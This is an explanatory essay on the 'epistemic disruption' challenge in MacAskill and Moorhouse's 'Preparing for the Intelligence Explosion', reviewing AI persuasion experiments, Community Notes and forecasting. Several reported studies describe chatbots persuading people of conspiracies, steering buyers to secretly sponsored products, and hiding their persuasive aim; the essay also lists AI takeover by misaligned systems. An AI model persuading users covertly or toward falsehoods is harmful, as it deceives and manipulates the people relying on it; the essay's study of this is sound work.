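# Epistemic disruption in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

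## What does the paper argue, and where does epistemic disruption fit?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is a paper by William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, and Fin Moorhouse. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could cope with the arrival of very powerful AI. Forethought published the paper on 11 March 2025, and a version appeared on the preprint server arXiv that June. The paper is about the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI takes over research, including research on AI itself, and progress becomes far faster. This could produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks.

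In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare for more problems than alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. They argue that some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some solutions work only if people start on them early. They are responding to a view they consider common among people who expect superintelligence, that the outcome is "all or nothing" and depends on alignment. On that view, if developers fail at alignment, AI permanently disempowers humanity, and if they succeed, people can hand every remaining problem to the aligned AI, so there is little point in preparing for anything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think alignment gets too little attention.

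Epistemic disruption is on that list. The term covers AI's good and bad effects on how people and societies work out what is true and what to do.

### A century in a decade

The list matters because MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in ten years or less. They compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. To estimate the rate for AI, they multiply several trends. As of early 2025, developers were increasing the computation in the largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these trends make training more than ten times as effective each year. The paper assumes that a tenfold gain in training effectiveness brings a roughly tenfold gain in the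 efficiency of running a model of fixed ability. The stock of chips for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying ten by 2.5 gives 25-fold annual growth in what AI could contribute to research, an increase of 2,400%. Dividing that by 4% annual growth in human research effort gives the paper's ratio of 600.

That ratio compares growth rates, not amounts, so it starts to matter only once AI's total contribution to research rivals that of the world's human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected this within two decades, and possibly well within one. Part of their evidence was that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is otherwise sceptical about the speed of what comes next, reported in November 2026 that the doubling time for certain software tasks had been closer to three or four months since 2024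 (Williams 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*).

Extra research effort does not turn into progress one for one. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and people who work at the same time duplicate one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse capture both effects with a standard equation from growth economics:

$$g_A = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of technology, $S$ is research effort, $A$ is the current level of technology, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ (0.75 in the paper) accounts for duplicated research, and $\beta$ (2.4) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With those values, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold in that time, roughly doubling every year.

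In the conservative scenario of "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and no self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI takes hold. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which gives more than three hundred years' worth of progress. Laboratories, clinical trials and physical equipment would slow progress, so the paper raises the increase in research effort required for a century's worth from a rounded 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. It still concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

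People and institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by replaying the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The faster pace matters because human thought doesn't accelerate. If every process had accelerated equally, only the dates would change. They also compare the replay to the same century at its ordinary pace, with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. Formal schedules add to the problem. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require fifteen days' public notice.

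### How solid is the premise?

The most carefully worked-out doubt is about the step from more researchers to faster progress. In the equation above, enough research effort can make technology advance as fast as one likes. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. Today's engineers, using today's tools, couldn't do this in ten minutes however many of them there were, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before moving on to the next. A million AI researchers would help only to the extent that they could split up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results.

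How much this matters depends on how fast the tools for dividing research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecast still holds. If they lag somewhat, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these is true, but he still thinks a technological explosion is probable.

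MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this problem in a footnote, where they credit Trammell with the point and work through a variant in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. In that variant, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6%. That is about thirteen times the starting rate, and fitting a century of progress into a decade requires ten times. The margin is thin, and the variant leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear once that difficulty is included. This concession deserves more prominence than a footnote, because the main text presents the result as having orders of magnitude to spare.

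Another objection weakens the paper's argument less. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, a view he discussed with the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026. But MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating software loop at only about even, and their conservative scenario doesn't include one.

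There is now some direct evidence on the narrower question of whether AI speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining the AI company Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A doubling at one company is much smaller and narrower than a tenfold speed-up of technology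 in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers it a real possibility that the feedback loop will speed up narrow abilities and not broad ones, though gains could spill over from one to the other.

Williams seems right to conclude that the sceptical arguments show, at most, that people who expect an explosion are wrong about its speed and scale. The strongest of these arguments are compatible with the direction of change those people expect.

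MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, in reply to readers who doubt the explosion will happen at all, that much of the preparation has little downside if it doesn't. They compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the fire has started. Their example is the "if-then" commitment, a promise to take some precaution only if a test reveals a dangerous new ability. The argument works well for such measures but less well for some of their other proposals, such as regulation that slows AI development, which would delay benefits whether or not an explosion was coming. It may be stronger for epistemic disruption than the insurance comparison suggests, because insurance pays out only after a fire, while a tool that helps people reason is useful even without an explosion. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Preparing despite uncertainty the grand challenges of AI*, makes the related point that current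 AI already creates some of the pressures on the paper's whole list of challenges.

### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important developments of such a period "grand challenges". They measure importance against the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly motivated by morality and works together towards the best outcome. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it raise or lower the expected value of all life that originates on Earth by at least 0.1% of that difference. The expected value uses the probabilities an idealised observer would assign on the evidence available when the challenge arises. It uses the correct values or, if no values are correct, the ones people would prefer on reflection.

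Nobody can calculate such a number. What the definition does convey is how low the bar sits compared with that for an existential risk, which Ord's book *The Precipice* defines as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. MacAskill and Moorhouse name three differences:

- A grand challenge need not be drastic. A technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources would qualify, although humanity would keep the other 99%.
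- The definition rests on probabilities and not on what remains possible. Suppose a stable regime ruled the whole world, and a successful revolution was possible but very unlikely. Humanity would still have its "potential", yet it would have lost most of the expected value of its future.
- The long-term future need not matter. Someone who cares only about the next few decades can apply the same test to those decades.

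The paper sorts the challenges under ten headings:

- AI takeover: misaligned AI systems could disempower the people trying to control them.
- Highly destructive technologies: engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny drones and far larger nuclear arsenals could make a global catastrophe more likely.
- Power-concentrating mechanisms: a ruler with a loyal automated army would no longer depend on human supporters, who can refuse orders.
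- Value lock-in mechanisms: a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of one perfectly loyal model, and so preserve its values indefinitely.
- AI agents and digital minds: societies will need rules on who is liable for what AI agents do, and on whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration.
- Space governance: whoever first claims resources beyond Earth could turn a temporary technological lead into lasting dominance.
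- New competitive pressures: races reward those who cut corners on safety, and new means of extortion reward the reckless.
- Epistemic disruption: AI could damage people's reasoning, for instance through mass persuasion, or improve it, for instance through fact-checking and forecasting.
- Abundance: explosive growth could make everyone rich, or leave the gains in a few hands.
- Unknown unknowns: many of the developments ahead may be ones nobody has yet imagined.

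### Why reasoning bears on the other nine

Most of the ten headings name a particular risk or an opportunity that people could miss. Epistemic disruption concerns the judgment people would use to deal with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that helping people make better decisions would bring progress on "most of the other grand challenges". It would even help with unknown unknowns, because a government that reasons well has a better chance of coping with a technology that no one foresaw and no treaty covers.

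Solutions to the challenges can also conflict. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project might ease the pressure to skimp on safety, but it might also give enormous power to whoever ran the project. Giving rights to digital beings could weaken their motive to seize power, but it could also rule out some techniques for aligning them. A specialist working on one challenge can easily make another worse, so someone has to weigh them together.

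For similar reasons, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect success or failure to correlate across challenges. A society that uses AI to reason better is less likely to mishandle other challenges through ignorance or manipulation. If AI damages a society's reasoning, that society would handle many problems badly at once.

An invented example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose each of the nine other challenges puts 2% of the future's value at stake, on the scale in the definition, and that people have a 30% chance of mishandling each one. Better decision-making cuts that chance to 25%. The gain is

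$$9 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.009$$

or 0.9% of the future's value, nine times the threshold for a grand challenge. With these stakes, an improvement of a little under 0.6 percentage points per challenge would already reach the threshold. A change of five points in the wrong direction would cost 0.9%.

The sum assumes that the stakes of the different challenges can be added together, but they may overlap. If AI takes over, most of what was at stake in space governance or abundance is already lost, so counting it again overstates the gain. The sum also assumes that better reasoning helps equally with every challenge. It should help a good deal where people fail through ignorance, as they might in drafting rules for digital minds, but much less against a would-be dictator who understands the situation and wants power anyway. It could even help him, since MacAskill and Moorhouse's discussion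 of competitive pressures includes "super-strategy", the use of AI to outmanoeuvre rivals. If only three of the nine challenges benefited, the gain would fall to 0.3%, still three times the threshold.

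## How could advanced AI make people reason worse?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve human reasoning on balance. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists four ways AI could do harm: super-persuasion, stubbornness against persuasion, viral ideologies, and a failure to act on important new ideas. Most of the experimental evidence concerns super-persuasion.

### Super-persuasion

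Super-persuasion is AI persuasion strong and cheap enough to win support even for false claims. Large budgets for persuasion already exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that propagandists spend perhaps ten billion dollars a year and digital advertisers spend hundreds of billions. Advertisers also learn quickly whether an advert has worked, so they can keep adjusting it. At present, anyone who wants to push a false claim needs skilled people to argue for it. Once AI can write fluent arguments aimed at narrow audiences, anyone could have the equivalent of a large team of lawyers, lobbyists and marketers.

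For evidence on AI persuasion, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" relies on a 2024 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. They found signs that persuasiveness grows with the logarithm of a model's size, so each tenfold increase in size would add about the same amount of persuasiveness. The best models wrote text that was only marginally more persuasive than text written by people.

Later experiments have superseded that study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 models about a political issue, and measured their agreement with a policy before and after on a 100-point scale. A tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Developers' choices about how to train a model after that initial stage could matter more, as two versions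 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size, differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive.

Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points, which weakens the paper's case for emphasizing narrowly targeted arguments. The results give more support to its claim that persuasion will be cheap. The researchers took a small open model and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the full system couldn't run on a laptop.

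The result on accuracy matters more for epistemic disruption. Across all the conversations, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since one model made more of them when told to make things up but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model that has to make a great many claims gets more of them wrong. If so, a company could spread falsehoods unintentionally, just by training its model to persuade.

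By 2026, AI was more persuasive than the best human persuaders researchers could recruit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

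AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and accurate and inaccurate claims counted about equally.

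People were also very bad at noticing the inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. The distinction is sound, but being able to inspect reasons protects people less than it seems to if they can't tell which ones are false.

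Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested more directly whether AI can persuade people of falsehoods. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could both raise and lower belief, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. The damage a persuasive model does therefore depends heavily on who builds it and writes its instructions.

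Companies will often have reason to give AI systems instructions that serve the companies' own interests. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. When a search engine placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot tried to persuade them. Fewer than a quarter of those who talked to the chatbot noticed any bias. Adding a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered the share choosing sponsored books only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. The experiment shows how much a seller could gain, though choosing an e-book is a low-stakes decision and nobody had to believe anything false.

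### Will people listen?

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part in a conversation. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to get people's attention first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to measure the difference. For eight weeks, some of their 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of those then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

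The small figure could mean that covert arguments are weak, or that most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Either way, persuading people through a chatbot is difficult, because they can avoid one that is openly persuasive, and a covert one can try to persuade them only when the relevant topic comes up.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

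*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found very few. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since many things affect an election and most of the money wasn't spent on conversations. Tadepalli gives stronger evidence from one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. The quality of the arguments probably wasn't the problem. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots outperformed standard campaign adverts in two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

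AI can already persuade people of false things if they give it their attention, but most people don't. This is reassuring about present-day elections but less so about an intelligence explosion, when people may turn to AI for advice on most of what they do and campaigns won't need to get their attention first.

### Stubbornness against persuasion

People who know that AI can argue well for anything have a good reason to stop trusting arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to deepfakes, AI-made images and recordings of things that never happened. Now that people know deepfakes are possible, they can dismiss any picture from a source they don't trust. The pace of an intelligence explosion would make this worse, because decision-makers would face a stream of conflicting AI advice too complex for them to judge. Much of that advice might be right, so AI persuasion could do harm without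 changing anyone's mind, by leading people to ignore AI systems that would have helped them.

This harm leads people to believe too little, whereas super-persuasion leads them to believe too much. To compare the two with an invented example, suppose someone hears 100 true claims and 100 false ones. A judgment is correct if the person accepts a true claim or rejects a false one.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct judgements out of 200 |
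|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 30 | 70 + 70 = 140 |
| Under super-persuasion | 75 | 60 | 75 + 40 = 115 |
| Under stubbornness | 40 | 15 | 40 + 85 = 125 |

Stubbornness cuts the person's false beliefs from 30 to 15, but it lowers their total because they also reject 30 true claims that they used to accept. The total depends on the gap between the first two columns, which measures how well the person tells good arguments from bad. General wariness doesn't widen that gap. If the person under super-persuasion responded by accepting half as many claims of each kind, their total would fall again, from 115 to 107.5.

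*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment on whether warnings make people harder to persuade. In it, 1,500 UK adults had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy while hiding its aim. People who got no warning moved 12.6 points towards the policy. Those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated moved about as much (13.1 points), probably because almost everyone had already realised they were talking to a machine. Other participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose, and moved only 6.3 points.

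Knowing the AI's motive made these people warier, though merely knowing that they were dealing with AI didn't make them stubborn. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't measure whether the warier participants discounted false claims more than true ones. They seem unlikely to have done so to any great extent, given how poorly listeners told the two apart in the experiments with debaters. The disclosure also reduced the estimated effect on all 60 policies the chatbots argued for, good and bad alike. Its effect seems closer to halving the influence of true and false claims alike than to helping people tell them apart, though nobody has shown this within a single experiment.

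### Viral ideologies

Some false ideas spread widely and last for centuries. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the myth that Jews murdered Christians to use their blood in rituals, and the belief in witches that led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. They also point out that fascism was defeated by military force rather than by argument. Some belief systems resist correction by teaching followers to ignore contrary evidence or reinterpret it as support.

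"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" gives two reasons why AI could make people reason worse. One is that people would suffer less for holding false beliefs. A farmer with wrong ideas about crops goes hungry, but someone supported by a largely automated economy could be wrong about almost everything and still have enough to eat. The other is that AI could search for ideas that spread. Until now, ideologies have evolved haphazardly, as people repeated some ideas and forgot others. An AI system could generate and test huge numbers of ideas and keep the ones people pass on, whether or not they were true.

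The paper's support for this is historical, and the experiments test it only indirectly. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts. Conversations that debunked a conspiracy theory greatly improved the posts, while conversations that promoted one had little effect on them. Stronger belief didn't make people spread the theory, which an ideology needs them to do. But the AI was trying to convince one listener, which is a different task from designing an idea that spreads.

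*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* casts some doubt on the idea that AI will entrench people's views. Researchers told chatbots either to strengthen people's political views or to weaken them. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but showed no sign of strengthening those views. This suggests that a chatbot is unlikely to create a cult through a few conversations.

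Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, describe a slower process, in which people and AI systems keep learning from each other's output and the range of ideas narrows. They think this is already happening. It could be dangerous even if no one designed a viral ideology, because false ideas would face less competition.

### Ignoring crucial considerations

A crucial consideration is an idea that, if taken seriously, would overturn existing plans. Heliocentrism and the theory of evolution both upset the social order of their day, and AI-driven research could produce several ideas as radical within a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that taking such ideas seriously could be destabilising, but they think the bigger risk may be that societies don't take them seriously enough. Institutions change slowly, and some people benefit from the old ways of doing things. People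 would also be stubborn about accepting these ideas from AI systems they had learned to distrust.

Suppose AI researchers found strong evidence that a widely used kind of AI system can suffer. Companies that depended on the system would dispute the finding, and the public would have learned to dismiss clever AI arguments after hearing many of them. The evidence could then have no effect, even if it were public and correct.

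Cases like this also change the calculation in the table, which treats every mistake as equally bad. Stubbornness becomes worse than super-persuasion once rejecting a truth does about 1.3 times as much harm as accepting a falsehood. The ratio could be far higher for a truth that should change a whole society's plans.

This harm concerns what institutions do, so persuasion experiments, which measure what individuals say they believe, don't capture it. A society can act on an idea that many of its members reject, provided that the people making the relevant decisions accept it. Large parts of the world's population still reject evolution, more than 160 years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, yet biologists and drug companies have relied on it for generations. During an intelligence explosion, however, decision-makers might not have generations to accept a new idea.

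### Disruption or collapse?

Some critics think the paper's list is too short or too mild. Yang and colleagues add cognitive offloading, the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking, which they fear could weaken people's abilities. This could happen even if the AI were honest and always right.

The blog post *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* accepts all four harms but argues that MacAskill and Moorhouse underrate how destabilising they would be. It predicts "collapse", a breakdown in how humanity decides what is true, rather than disruption. On this view, the remedies they propose, such as AI fact-checking and forecasting, assume a stability that an intelligence explosion might destroy. Fact-checking works when people disagree about the facts but agree on what counts as evidence, and that agreement would be lost if AI overturned basic assumptions about consciousness or even logic. Forecasting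 systems would need a track record before people trusted them, and there might be no time to build one. The market would not reliably favour honest AI either, because many users might prefer systems that comforted or flattered them.

A commenter on the post replied that most of this is too dramatic. Philosophers already disagree about causality and consciousness, and their disagreement hardly affects anyone trying to understand politics. People can still check a source's reasoning and abandon the source if the reasoning is nonsense. And people mostly hold wild beliefs when being wrong does them little harm. Some think the Earth is a few thousand years old, but almost nobody is mistaken about which side of the road to drive on. The first two replies are convincing. The third is less reassuring, because the worry about viral ideologies is that more and more beliefs will become like those about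 the age of the Earth.

The author has since retreated from much of the argument. In a later note, the author called the language overly dramatic and reported only 30% confidence in the specific claims. The author still gave a 70% chance of collapse if an intelligence explosion occurs, but that forecast needs better support than claims the author mostly doubts. In March 2026 the author added that society could probably avoid collapse if it managed to deploy a set of AI reasoning tools that Forethought had described.

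The point about time holds up best, since it doesn't require anyone to refute logic, but it is less simple than the post suggests. If events sped up tenfold, a forecasting system could be judged on far more predictions each year, so its track record could grow quickly. But people might still take as long as before to trust that record.

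## How could advanced AI help people reason better?

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could check facts and arguments, forecast events, and give advice that improves on unaided human judgement. The evidence is strongest for fact-checking, which AI already does on a large scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that users will prefer honest AI systems, and that competition will therefore reward the companies that build them.

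### Checking facts

Professional fact-checkers have little influence on most people's views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is because few people use or trust fact-checking organisations, and because people can accept a correction to one claim without giving up the political view it supported. They don't blame a shortage of evidence. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues describe other problems they saw at Twitter (now X): checks often took several days, small teams couldn't keep up with a whole social network, and many users didn't want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading.

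Their answer was Community Notes. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X then shows the notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the algorithm does this by splitting each rating into parts. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that person $u$ gives note $n$ as

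$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the rater tends to be, and $f_n$ is the note's slant. The rater's viewpoint, $f_u$, is inferred from their past ratings and in practice closely tracks left-right politics. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for politics, and X shows the note if $i_n$ is high enough.

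An invented example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose 90 raters lean left and 10 lean right. Every left-leaning rater gives note A the top score of 1 and every right-leaning rater gives it 0, so it averages 0.9. Note B averages 0.8 on both sides, so A would win on average score. But if the left and right viewpoints are −1 and +1, and the first two terms are ignored, the equation gives A a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of −0.5, and B a helpfulness of 0.8 and no slant, so B ranks higher.

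The system measures agreement rather than truth, but Baxter and colleagues argue that deeply divided people tend to agree only on accurate notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites some support for this from an outside study, in which 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were rated entirely accurate. It also cites a study that found reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared.

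MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested in March 2025 that AI could build on Community Notes. That June, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed letting AI write notes alongside people, with only people rating them, and X adopted this arrangement in September. By June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, X's own AI writer was producing 52% of the notes X displayed. The number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since X began allowing AI writers. Much of this is new coverage, since no person had proposed a note on 42% of the posts that ended up with one.

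The best evidence on quality comes from Li and Bakker, who ran their own AI writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings from ordinary volunteers. On a 100-point scale, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. The AI writer did best on health and conspiracy theories, which have established sources to cite, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

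Even so, X displayed 13% of Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI notes usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports the opposite for AI writers as a whole, with X displaying 18.0% of their notes and 8.9% of human notes over seven months. But those AI writers and the human volunteers covered different posts, so this comparison is a poorer guide to quality.

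AI has mostly solved the shortage of writers for fact-checking notes, but not the shortage of raters or the disagreement among them. Renée DiResta, who studies online rumours, built an AI writer to correct false claims about American elections. Her *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. State officials and the Associated Press disputed it, and both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none won enough agreement among raters to appear. DiResta reported in *Briefing* (2026) that about 88% of all notes are waiting for more ratings. Because raters are people, an intelligence explosion would produce far more claims to check without giving raters more time.

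The same article revealed that X itself runs the six accounts that wrote 55% of the notes rated helpful in September 2026. Volunteers still decide which notes appear, but X designed the system partly to avoid correcting people itself. Other platforms are harder to judge. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have each built a version based on X's published algorithm, but none publishes its own code or data, according to Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Community Notes*. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

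### Checking arguments

In a conversation, AI can address a person's particular reasons for believing something, for as long as they want to talk, whereas a note gives every reader the same correction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this on conspiracy beliefs, which are thought to be among the hardest to change.

The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and each person rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of two three-round conversations with the AI. In one, which took about eight minutes, the AI argued against the theory and responded to the person's evidence. In the control conversation, it discussed an unrelated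 topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

Belief fell by about 20% among people whose theory the AI had argued against, and by no more than 3% in the control group. In the first of their two experiments, the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation. The AI seems to have argued honestly, since a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the assessed claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

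In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the screening rules in the text didn't match those used in the published analysis, and that problems with the public dataset made some figures hard to reproduce. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, but they still show a fall in belief of roughly 20% that lasted two months.

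A 20% fall is large for a short conversation, but someone who starts at 80 on the scale still ends at 64, which counts as belief. In the original figures for the first experiment, 27% of people ended up below the midpoint after arguing with the AI, compared with 2% of the control group. The conversations had less effect on people who considered the theory most important to their worldview. They also had less effect on people who distrusted AI, so the general stubbornness that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear would weaken this benefit too.

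The same researchers then studied why it worked. In *Just the facts*, they varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse report the main finding that the AI succeeded by citing relevant facts, not through a more general skill at persuasion. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on whether people think they are talking to a machine. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants in which it held either way.

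Later experiments extended the result to more politically important beliefs. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. Talking to the AI lowered their confidence in this belief more than simply being told they were wrong. Tailoring the arguments to their values worked no better than tailoring the information. The strongest believers changed most, though their confidence also had the most room to drop. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) found a lasting reduction in those beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored both studies, so neither is an independent replication.

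Later experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which AI argued both for and against conspiracy theories, give some reason for hope. Very large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth, and a later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. AI argument-checking could therefore help people even after they have been deceived, though a committed believer may never start such a conversation unprompted.

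### Forecasting

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI will predict events better than the best human forecasters. This would help decision-makers directly and give the public a way to find out which AI systems deserve trust, because anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% averages 0.25. A much lower average over hundreds of questions is hard to get by luck.

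When the paper appeared in early 2025, expert forecasters still beat the best AI models on ForecastBench, a test that compares the two. AI has improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of which would do better now.

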